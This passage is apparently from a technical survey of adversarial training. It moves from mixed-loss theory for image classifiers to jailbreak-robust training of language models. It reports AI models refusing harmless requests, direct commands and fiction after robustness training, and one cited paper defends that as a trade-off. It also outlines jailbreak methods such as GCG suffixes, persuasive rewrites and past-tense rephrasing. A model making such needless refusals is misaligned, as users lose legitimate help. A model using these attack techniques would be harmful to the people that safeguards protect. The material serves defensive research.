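The dependence doesn't bias the average, but treating the 2,000 losses as independent would make the standard error about 25% too small.

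Pairing each clean image with its attacked version gives a more precise estimate of the average difference between the two losses. If each loss has variance σ² and the two losses in a pair have correlation 0.8, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − 0.8) = 0.4σ². If the losses came from unrelated images, the variance would be 2σ². A thousand pairs therefore measure the average difference as precisely as 5,000 clean images and 5,000 other attacked ones.

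When a batch contains both a clean image and its adversarial version, the two examples are not independent. Replacing some clean images with their adversarial versions, instead of adding those versions to the batch, avoids this dependence because each image appears only once. In either kind of batch, batch normalisation still makes the network's output for each image depend on the other images during training.

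### Treating the attack as part of the loss

Most of the training-time problem disappears if the attack counts as part of the loss function and not as part of the data. For each original pair (x, y), define

g(θ, x, y) = α L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) L\*(θ, x, y)

Each original pair contributes one number, its mixed loss. If the pairs are i.i.d., these losses are also i.i.d. for any fixed parameters, however strongly the clean and worst-case losses of one image are correlated. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) uses this approach for α = 0. The approach also works with the attacked loss in place of the worst-case loss, as long as the attack on each image depends only on that image's pair, the parameters and the attack's own random starting point.

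This approach cannot help against an attacker who repeats one mistake, because it still assumes that new pairs arrive independently. It also leaves the attack gap open, because a theorem about the attacked loss can show that a low value in training carries over to new images, but not that the worst-case loss is low on the training images or the new ones.

Training also chooses the parameters using the training pairs, so a result for fixed parameters is not enough. Learning theorists either prove a bound that holds for every model training might choose or show that no single pair has much influence on the choice. The usual theorems of both kinds apply to adversarial training, but the worst-case loss weakens their guarantees.

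### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Given n examples z₁, …, zₙ, assign each a random sign sᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the function h in the class that best matches the signs. The complexity is the average result over all assignments of signs:

Rad = (1/n) E [ max over h of Σᵢ sᵢ h(zᵢ) ]

If the loss always lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the class satisfies

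expected worst-case loss ≤ average worst-case training loss + 2B · Rad + 3B √(log(2/δ)/(2n))

where Rad is the complexity of the worst-case losses. (Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so the theorem needs a capped version of it.)

For linear classifiers whose weights have a Euclidean length of at most W, Yin and colleagues prove that the complexity under attack is never lower than the ordinary complexity, and that it exceeds it by at most

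εW √(d/n)

where d is the number of input values. They also prove that the complexity under attack is at least a constant times this quantity, so a dependence on d is unavoidable. If the limit applies to ‖w‖₁ instead, the extra term is only εW/√n. This makes sense because an attack lowers a linear classifier's margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁. In their MNIST experiments, penalising ‖w‖₁ reduced the gap between training and test results under attack.

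The contrast with ordinary training is smaller for images than this suggests, because the ordinary complexity depends on the length of the input vectors, which also grows with the number of pixels. If pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5 and ε is 8/255, the extra term is less than 9% of the ordinary complexity for any d and n. The linear theorem therefore cannot explain gaps as large as the one Yin and colleagues cite for CIFAR-10, where a network's accuracy under attack was about 96% on training images and 47% on test images.

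For neural networks, they prove a lower bound on the complexity that includes a term proportional to ε√(d/n). They compare it with the ordinary upper bound, which grows only logarithmically with the network's dimensions but also assumes a further limit on the weights, so the two bounds are not fully comparable. A lower bound on the complexity of a whole class also doesn't imply that the network found by training will generalise badly.

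These bounds are of little use for predicting the accuracy of a real network. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) describes the existing bounds as too loose and, in many settings, vacuous. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) adds that some analyses bound the complexity of a substitute loss, and that such a bound does not limit the gap for the real loss.

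### Sample complexity

Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the sample complexity for clean and robust accuracy in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yθ\* plus normal noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The vector θ\* has length √d, and σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

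In this model, one example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. For robust error, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is provably enough when ε is at most 1/4 and not extremely small. At the largest noise level the model allows, with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, provably no algorithm can achieve a robust error much better than guessing. Both bounds omit constant factors.

For example, let d = 10,000, let every entry of θ\* be +1 or −1, and let σ = 5 and ε = 0.25. The learner uses a single example, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example the margin averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so clean mistakes are very rare. But noise makes most of the weights large, so ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700. An attack lowers the margin by 0.25 × 40,700 ≈ 10,200, so the classifier is then right only about half the time.

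Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. This brings ‖w‖₁ to about 21,500, so the attack lowers the margin by only 5,400 and robust error falls well below 1%. The clean task needed only one example because the noise in different weights mostly cancels, whereas the attack's effect depends on the absolute size of every weight.

The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, so no choice of clean weight can avoid it, but it does depend on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one example. This fits the earlier observation that robust MNIST networks learn to threshold their pixels. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly.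 The gains from robust self-training with 500,000 extra images support that view.

### Algorithmic stability

An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant s if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on any input by at most s. The expected gap between training and test loss is then also at most s.

Proofs of stability for ordinary training usually assume a smooth loss, one whose gradient changes only slightly when the parameters change slightly. The worst-case loss can violate this assumption, because a tiny change in the parameters can move the worst perturbation to the opposite side of the allowed set. In the earlier example with a worst-case loss of |θ|, the gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Xing, Song and Cheng argue in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* that this makes adversarial training less stable than ordinary training.

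*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) bounds the size of the jump. If moving the input by one unit changes the parameter gradient by at most L_z, the jump is at most 2L_zε. In the |θ| example, L_z and ε are both 1, so the bound is 2, exactly the size of the jump. The paper calls a loss with this kind of bound approximately smooth.

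The bounds below are for T training steps on n examples with a small constant learning rate a, and they omit constant factors. They assume the loss is convex in the parameters and its slope is at most L.

| Analysis | Bound on the gap between training and test loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, smooth loss | aL²T/n |
| Xing and colleagues | aL²√T + aL²T/n |
| Xiao and colleagues | aLL_zεT + aL²T/n |

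The bound from Xing and colleagues does not depend on the budget ε, while the bound from Xiao and colleagues grows with ε and reduces to the ordinary bound when ε is zero. With L = L_z = 1, ε = 0.03 and n = 50,000, the ε term in the second bound is about 1,500 times as large as the other term.

*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) uses on-average stability, which replaces the worst possible training set with the average over training sets drawn from the data distribution. Its bound for a single pass through the data also depends on how much gradients vary between examples and how far the initial model is from the best one. The bound still contains the term aLL_zεT.

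That term does not shrink as n grows, which would mean extra data can never close the gap. This is too pessimistic for the linear classifiers above, where the extra Rademacher complexity falls to zero with more data. Convexity is also a strong assumption for a deep network. *PRBench* (2025) drops it and assumes a decreasing learning rate, but its bound also has a part that remains however large the training set is.

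The same argument extends to the mixed loss. The clean loss has no jumps, so a clean weight of α multiplies the largest jump by 1 − α. An even mixture halves the ε term in Xiao and colleagues' bound, for both the gap in worst-case loss and the gap in mixed loss. This is a theoretical reason to expect clean data to help generalisation under attack. It doesn't guarantee a lower worst-case loss on new images, because a higher clean weight can also raise the worst-case loss on the training images.

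### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point in adversarial training, error under attack keeps falling on training images but rises on test images. They call this robust overfitting. Ordinary networks, by contrast, can usually train for a long time without getting worse on test images.

| Dataset | ε | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
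|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Robust overfitting is not the same as catastrophic overfitting, because here the test uses the same kind of attack as training.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest error came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 of 200. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting, and their best results were worse. Wider networks had lower error but overfitted too.

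Early stopping was the most reliable remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the ResNet-18 checkpoint that performed best on them under attack. Its robust test error was 46.9%, close to the run's lowest value of 46.7%. Without early stopping, the lowest final robust errors were 55.2% with an L2 penalty on the weights, 53.0% with an L1 penalty, 49.1% with mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels) and 48.8% with cutout (which masks part of each image).

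With early stopping, plain PGD training of a wide network had a robust error of 42.3% at its best checkpoint, slightly lower than the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Some of the 9.6-point lead that TRADES had over training on adversarial examples alone in the original comparison may therefore be due to when each run stopped. Rice and colleagues chose this checkpoint on the test set, but their validation experiment suggests that this made little difference.

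### Does the shifting distribution cause it?

Tian and Mao tested whether the induced distribution has something to do with robust overfitting. They saved checkpoints during PGD training and did the following for each one:

1. Attack every training and test image with the checkpoint's parameters, and keep the results.
2. Train a new network from scratch on the attacked training images, without any further attacks.
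3. Measure its error on the attacked test images.

On CIFAR-10, the new networks' average test error rose from 3.6% at checkpoint 80 to 23.9% at checkpoint 120, just as robust overfitting set in. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 19% to 49%. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, it rose from 21.7% to 38.5% between checkpoints 20 and 60. On MNIST, where there was no robust overfitting, the error stayed low. Changing the strength of weight decay on CIFAR-10 raised or lowered robust overfitting and the new networks' error together.

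New networks had more trouble learning from the later surrogates, even when the training set was frozen. This suggests that the changes in the surrogates during training are not the only problem. If they were, networks trained on a frozen set should have generalised well at every checkpoint.

Tian and Mao connect this difficulty to local dispersion, which they measure by starting the attack from two random points near the same image and taking the squared distance between the two results. Dispersion grew during training, even as the surrogates moved closer to the clean images on average. They also prove a bound on the generalisation gap that rises with dispersion. The evidence is a correlation, and they do not claim a full explanation.

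Tian and Mao treat the attacked training and test images as i.i.d. samples from the same induced distribution, but the checkpoint had already been trained on the training images and not on the test images. Late in training, the attack fails on nearly all training images but still succeeds on many test images, so the perturbations in the two sets may differ systematically. That difference alone could make a new network do badly on the attacked test images. Repeating the experiment with two sets of images that the checkpoint was not trained on would help settle whether it does.

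In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation. They ranked CIFAR-10 training images by average loss during training, then trained networks on the easiest 10,000, the hardest 10,000 or a random 10,000. With PGD, training on the random images led to robust overfitting, but training on the easiest did not. Networks trained on the hardest images had near-trivial test performance, even with longer training or a different optimiser. They conclude that fitting hard adversarial examples causes the overfitting. Many of the hardest images are unusual, and some are ambiguous or mislabelled.

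This explanation could be compatible with the shifting distribution, since fitting hard images may require a more complicated decision boundary, which could spread the attack directions. Other researchers have blamed sharp minima, incorrect labels after perturbation and the non-smooth loss. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* proposes a training method that handles the non-smooth part of the problem separately.

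### Does clean data reduce robust overfitting?

None of these experiments varied the clean weight, so there is only indirect evidence on whether mixing helps. Ordinary training, with a clean weight of 1, does not overfit in this way. Liu and colleagues found no severe overfitting when they trained on clean images, even the hardest 10,000, and found that overfitting got worse as ε increased. A mixture might therefore overfit more than clean training but less than adversarial training, as the stability bound suggests.

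TRADES is the closest test of whether a clean loss prevents robust overfitting, because it keeps one throughout training. When Rice and colleagues ran it to the end on CIFAR-10, its robust error still rose from 44.1% to 50.6%, so the clean loss was not enough. The increase of 6.5 points is slightly smaller than the 8.2 points for PGD training, but the clean loss may not explain the difference, because TRADES also replaces the loss on labelled adversarial examples with a consistency penalty.

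Stronger evidence supports adding new images than adding clean copies of the same ones. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier. The lowest robust error was 40.2%, down from 46.7% without the extra images. Error late in training averaged 47.1% and varied widely between epochs, so early stopping was still necessary. They applied the attack to the extra images too, so the gain came from more varied training data, not from a higher weight on the clean loss.

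## Mixed losses in the adversarial training of language models

A language model takes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written p(y | x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, get harmful answers anyway. Adversarial training is meant to make models refuse these prompts too.

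A token either changes or stays the same, so an attacker cannot change every token slightly, as one can with the pixels of an image. The attacker also wants a particular kind of answer, so the attack raises the probability of a chosen harmful response instead of lowering the probability of the correct one.

A clean image and its attacked version share one correct label, but in language-model training the attacked prompts are harmful requests that the model should refuse, and the clean prompts are ordinary requests that it should answer well. Mądry and colleagues' argument for dropping the clean term therefore fails here, because an ordinary request is not a perturbed version of a harmful one. A model that refuses everything can have an adversarial loss near zero while being useless, so training needs something else to protect the answers to ordinary requests.

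### A full objective

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

α_t · [−log p(s | x + δ)] + α_a · [log p(h | x + δ)] + α_u · [−log p(y | u)]

Here x is a harmful request, δ is the attacker's perturbation, s is a fixed refusal, h is the harmful answer the attacker wants, and y is a good answer to an ordinary request u. The first two terms are averages over harmful requests and the third is an average over ordinary ones. Each coefficient controls one pressure on the model:

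- α_t sets how strongly training pushes the model towards the refusal.
- α_a sets how strongly it pushes the model away from the harmful answer.
- α_u sets how strongly it protects ordinary answers.

Xhonneux and colleagues set the coefficients to 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so ordinary data get half the total weight. They also use seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. As written, the objective averages the loss over each dataset separately, so this ratio makes the ordinary term less noisy without giving it more weight.

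Suppose the model under attack gives the refusal a probability of 0.6 and the harmful answer 0.05, and its loss on ordinary data is 1.2. The total is 0.26 − 1.50 + 1.2 = −0.04. If an update cuts the probability of the harmful answer to 0.01 but raises the ordinary loss to 1.8, the total falls to −0.25, so training moves toward the less useful model. With the ordinary loss weighted by α_u = 1.5, the same update would raise the total from 0.56 to 0.65.

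The second term, log p(h | x + δ), has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it long after the harmful answer has become unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate the loss, and that models stopped answering harmless requests when it fell too low. They therefore clamp it at −5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7%, and clamp the refusal term at 0.5. The earlier guarantee that a low mixed loss limits the adversarial part assumed losses of zero or more, so it doesn't hold when a term is negative.

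An earlier version of the second term is −log(1 − p(h | x + δ)), which never falls below zero and has almost no effect once p is small. At p = 0.01, its slope with respect to log p is about 0.01, while the slope of log p is always 1. Xhonneux and colleagues tried this version but found no settings that made a model robust while keeping it useful.

### Surrogates made of tokens

The earlier version comes from *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks that also introduced a training method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). R2D2's surrogates are harmful requests, each followed by a suffix of tokens that a search called GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) has optimised. For a model with 7 billion parameters, GCG takes about 20 minutes per prompt on a data-centre GPU, which is far too slow to repeat from scratch at every training step.

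R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 prompts with adversarial suffixes. Before each weight update, it draws eight of them, improves their suffixes against the current model for five search steps, and computes the two adversarial terms and an ordinary fine-tuning loss. Every 50 updates, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the suffixes varied.

The resulting model, based on Mistral 7B, gave harmful answers to 5.9% of GCG attacks, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. It improved less against attacks unlike the ones used in training, such as those in which another language model rewrites the request. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, it scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for a version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions.

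### Surrogates made of vectors

A language model turns each token into a vector called an embedding. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), Xhonneux and colleagues perturb these vectors directly, limiting the Euclidean length of each change to ε. The perturbed vectors rarely correspond to any text, but gradients are available everywhere, so a ten-step attack like PGD works. By their count, the attack takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for an R2D2 update.

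Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's hidden activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, attack four layers at once, each with its own perturbation budget, on the theory that inner layers represent more abstract features. Adding embedding and latent attacks to ordinary refusal training on Llama 3 8B reduced the success rate of GCG attacks from 3.9% to 0.9%, and of attacks written by another model from 14.3% to 3.3%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. On Llama 2, the method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

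Sheshadri and colleagues also needed ordinary data to keep training stable. On this data, they tried both the usual loss on good answers and a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those it gave before adversarial training. The KL penalty generally worked better on Llama 3. They suggest that it better preserves a capable model's abilities when the ordinary dataset is of lower quality than the model's own answers. The penalty in TRADES instead compares the same model's outputs on clean and attacked inputs.

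*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) further reduces the compute needed by generating latent perturbations on a pruned copy of the model. It tests the full model against attacks on sentiment analysis and spam detection, tasks that are closer to image classification than to refusal.

### Combined surrogates

*MixAT* (2025) combines text and embedding attacks by rewriting a harmful request persuasively, then perturbing the embeddings of the rewritten version. By default, it uses rewritten requests in half of the batches and the originals in the other half, and perturbs the embeddings in both. A variant called DualAT alternates between rewritten requests without perturbations and original requests with them.

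The paper compares the methods on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, using 40 harmful requests. It counts a request as broken if any of seven attacks succeeds, including sending the request unchanged. The last column uses XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to provoke needless refusals.

| Training | Broken by at least one attack | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 100% | 56.2% | 98.8% |
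| R2D2 | 77.5% | 56.1% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 70.0% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| LAT, fine-tuning loss on ordinary data | 52.5% | 22.9% | 38.4% |
| LAT, KL penalty on ordinary data | 97.5% | 55.4% | 93.2% |
| Rewritten requests only | 77.5% | 56.4% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 22.5% | 56.1% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 55.8% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 7.5% | 55.9% | 56.4% |

The LAT results may understate how well the method works, because the researchers trained those models themselves and struggled to tune them. On Llama 3 8B, attacks succeeded on 40% of requests with the publicly released LAT model, compared with 67.5% with the researchers' own version.

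Raising the share of rewritten requests from zero to 10% cut the share of broken requests from 75% to 22.5%. Above 10% there was no clear trend, and the lowest share of broken requests was 5%, with 60% rewritten. This ratio mixes two kinds of harmful request, so it is not a clean weight. It had little effect on MMLU.

### Why the continuous loss is not a bound

Unlike the attacked loss on an image, the loss on perturbed embeddings is not a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the perturbations can reach vectors that no text produces. The attack can therefore be stronger than any real change of tokens. However, a rewritten request can have entirely different tokens and a different length, which puts it far outside the small region around the original embeddings.

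A toy example shows both effects. Suppose each embedding is a single number, the request is a token at 0, and the vocabulary also has tokens at 1 and 3. The adversarial loss is 0.2 at 0, 1.0 at 0.5, 0.4 at 1 and 2.0 at 3. In training, a continuous attack with ε = 0.5 can reach the loss of 1.0. An attacker who can substitute only the token at 1 can raise the loss to just 0.4, less than the model faced in training, but one who can also use the token at 3 can raise it to 2.0.

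The continuous loss would be an upper bound on the discrete worst case if every allowed text lay within the perturbation region and the attack found the true maximum there, but neither is generally true. It would be a lower bound if the perturbed vectors always matched some allowed text, but they usually don't.

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether robustness carries over from vectors to text. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of four models, so this is thin evidence. On Mistral 7B, CAT cut the success rate of GCG from 87.5% to 17.5%, but cut that of attacks written by another model only from 90% to 77.5%. When the researchers removed the limit ε, the continuous attack broke every model, including the adversarially trained ones.

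Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study linear transformers that learn regression tasks from examples in the prompt, where an attacker changes the last few examples. Under strong assumptions, they prove an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the embedding perturbations allowed in training get larger. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. Adding a penalty on the variance of these values gave a better trade-off between robustness and utility on six real language models. The theorem does not cover such models, so it offers only a possible explanation for why training on embedding perturbations helps them resist prompt attacks.

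### Reducing or replacing the ordinary-data term

Nobody seems to have published a sweep of α_u with everything else fixed. The closest test is a second method from Xhonneux and colleagues, CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation), which uses no ordinary data at all. Let r be the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer. CAPO measures how much larger r is for the trained model under attack than for the original model without one, and minimises

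(increase in r − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, the target increase is 2, so training stops raising the likelihood of the refusal relative to the harmful answer once it has grown about sevenfold. This target limits training in place of the ordinary term.

| Model and training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | Success of attacks written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 69.4% | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
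| Phi-3-mini, CAT (ordinary data) | 67.3% | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO (none) | 67.2% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B, original | 38.9% | 100% | 70% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B, CAT (ordinary data) | 38.3% | 100% | 5% | 15% |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO (none) | 37.5% | 100% | 17.5% | 12.5% |

Removing the ordinary data did not make either model refuse everything, and Phi-3-mini refused fewer harmless requests with CAPO than with CAT. But CAPO also changes the adversarial loss, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the data. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the R2D2 objective, by contrast, needed its ordinary term to keep the model from refusing every prompt. A method can probably do without ordinary data only if it has another way to limit how much training changes the model.

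The size of that limit affects both accuracy and robustness. In tests on Gemma, raising β from near zero to 0.5, which lowers the target, increased MMLU accuracy from about 25% (the level of guessing) to 38%. It also made the GCG attack much easier, reducing the attack's loss from 6.1 to 0.8. β therefore has a similar role to a clean weight.

The adversarial part of CAPO is also necessary. Training Gemma and Phi-3-mini on the same preferences without an attack changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points in either direction.

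### Needless refusals

Standard tests of ability can miss the damage that an ordinary-data term is supposed to prevent. In the comparison on Zephyr-7B, the R2D2 model lost almost nothing on MMLU but refused two-thirds of the harmless requests. This is partly because researchers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message in real use. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the template, the original Zephyr refused none of the 5,700 MMLU questions, while the R2D2 model refused 308 and Zephyr trained with CAT refused 217.

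The R2D2 model also refused to tell a story when the user gave a direct command but agreed when asked politely. Harmful requests in its training data are mostly commands, so the model seems to have learned to refuse requests phrased as commands. This resembles label leaking in image classifiers.

Ordinary data that look nothing like harmful requests cannot correct such a shortcut. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore combines 4,500 general instructions with 200 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The method penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour on this set, and a coefficient λ controls the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

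Another approach is to adjust the harmful part of the mixture. In the ablations of *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025), strengthening a model's defences lowered attack success but increased needless refusals. Reweighting the loss on individual malicious examples reduced those refusals. Augmenting the data with more context also reduced them, but made the model less safe.

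Some needless refusals may be hard to avoid. *CHASE* (2026), which trains against attacks found by reinforcement learning, reports that most of the harmless requests its model refuses involve fiction, games or role-play. The paper defends this as a tradeoff for robustness, since jailbreaks often use the same framings. That may suit some products, but it would be a serious defect in a writing assistant.

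### Recent results and stronger tests

*MixAT* has some of the strongest results under the any-attack rule. On Qwen2.5-32B, it reduced the share of harmful requests that were broken to 7.5%, compared with 82.5% for CAT. But the MixAT model answered only 47.2% of the harmless XSTest requests, down from 98.8% before training. On Llama 3 8B, 25% of harmful requests were still broken, and the model answered only 40% of the harmless ones.

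The paper's checks show that such figures are uncertain. With 40 harmful requests, each one accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Three runs of the attacks against the same CAT model broke 40%, 55% and 70% of the requests. Three training runs of MixAT on Zephyr produced models that answered between 62.8% and 88.4% of the harmless requests, so small differences in needless refusals mean little. In a test on 240 requests that left out the slow GCG attack, MixAT's failure rate was 6.7% and CAT's was 56.2%, which suggests that the large difference between the methods is real.

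Compressing the model to four bits per weight, the default in these tests, can also make it look more robust. When neither training nor testing used compression, the share of requests on which attacks succeeded rose from 15% to 22.5% for MixAT and from 67.5% to 90% for CAT.

Research in 2026 has focused more on which harmful prompts training should cover. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) points out that adversarially trained models can still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. The training set misses these natural prompts, and perturbing embeddings around the existing prompts does not cover them.

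Hu and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given response, to produce 1,000 candidate prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours. They keep the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour and run continuous adversarial training on them, with a KL penalty on ordinary requests. They report considerably higher robustness than earlier methods, including against attacks that don't target one specific model.

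They also prove that the average worst-case loss on the generated prompts differs from the average on real ones by at most 2Mτ, where M is a cap on the loss and τ is the average distance between the two distributions of prompts. With M = 5 and τ = 0.1, the difference is at most 1. The bound accounts for using generated prompts instead of real ones but not for the attack gap, because the theorem uses the true worst-case perturbation of each prompt.

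*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the continuous attack and gives more weight to the adversarial examples with the highest losses. All these methods are still hard to compare. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) observes that researchers usually design a method around a single kind of attack and rarely test whether its robustness transfers.

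### Comparison with image classifiers

The finding that carries over most clearly to language models is that a narrow test overstates robustness. GCG did not get the R2D2 model to comply with any of the 40 requests, but the model complied with 77.5% of them under at least one of the seven attacks. A stronger attack on an image classifier usually searches the same small region more thoroughly, but a stronger attack on a language model may use a completely different kind of prompt, so running the training attack for longer is not enough.

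Generating new attacks during training matters in both settings. In MixAT's experiments, generating all the attacks on the original model before training raised the share of requests on which an attack succeeded from 15% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3 8B. Mixing ordinary data with attacks generated in advance is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training.

Language models also show a trade-off between robustness and usefulness, and developers can adjust it after training. Both CAT and MixAT train small additions to frozen weights, and multiplying these additions by a constant changes the strength of the defence. For MixAT on Zephyr-7B, constants between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of ability, while values above 1 caused many more refusals.

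Training with one-step attacks has so far looked better for text than for images. CAPO with one attack step lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps. However, Xhonneux and colleagues tested the one-step version on only one model and against only GCG. FGSM-trained image classifiers also looked robust until someone tried a stronger attack.

Language models trained with mixed losses show less sign of the collapse that mixed batches can cause in image classifiers, including transformer-based ones. This may be because a language model should treat harmful and ordinary requests differently, whereas an image classifier must give the same label to an image and its adversarial version. The goals of refusing harmful requests and answering ordinary ones then conflict mainly on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which is where needless refusals appear.

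The i.i.d. assumption fails for language models too. An attacker can ask a chatbot the same question many times, and most chatbots choose their words partly at random. In the MixAT tests on Llama 3 8B, making the word choice more random barely changed the average rate of harmful answers but raised the chance that at least one of ten attempts would get a harmful answer.
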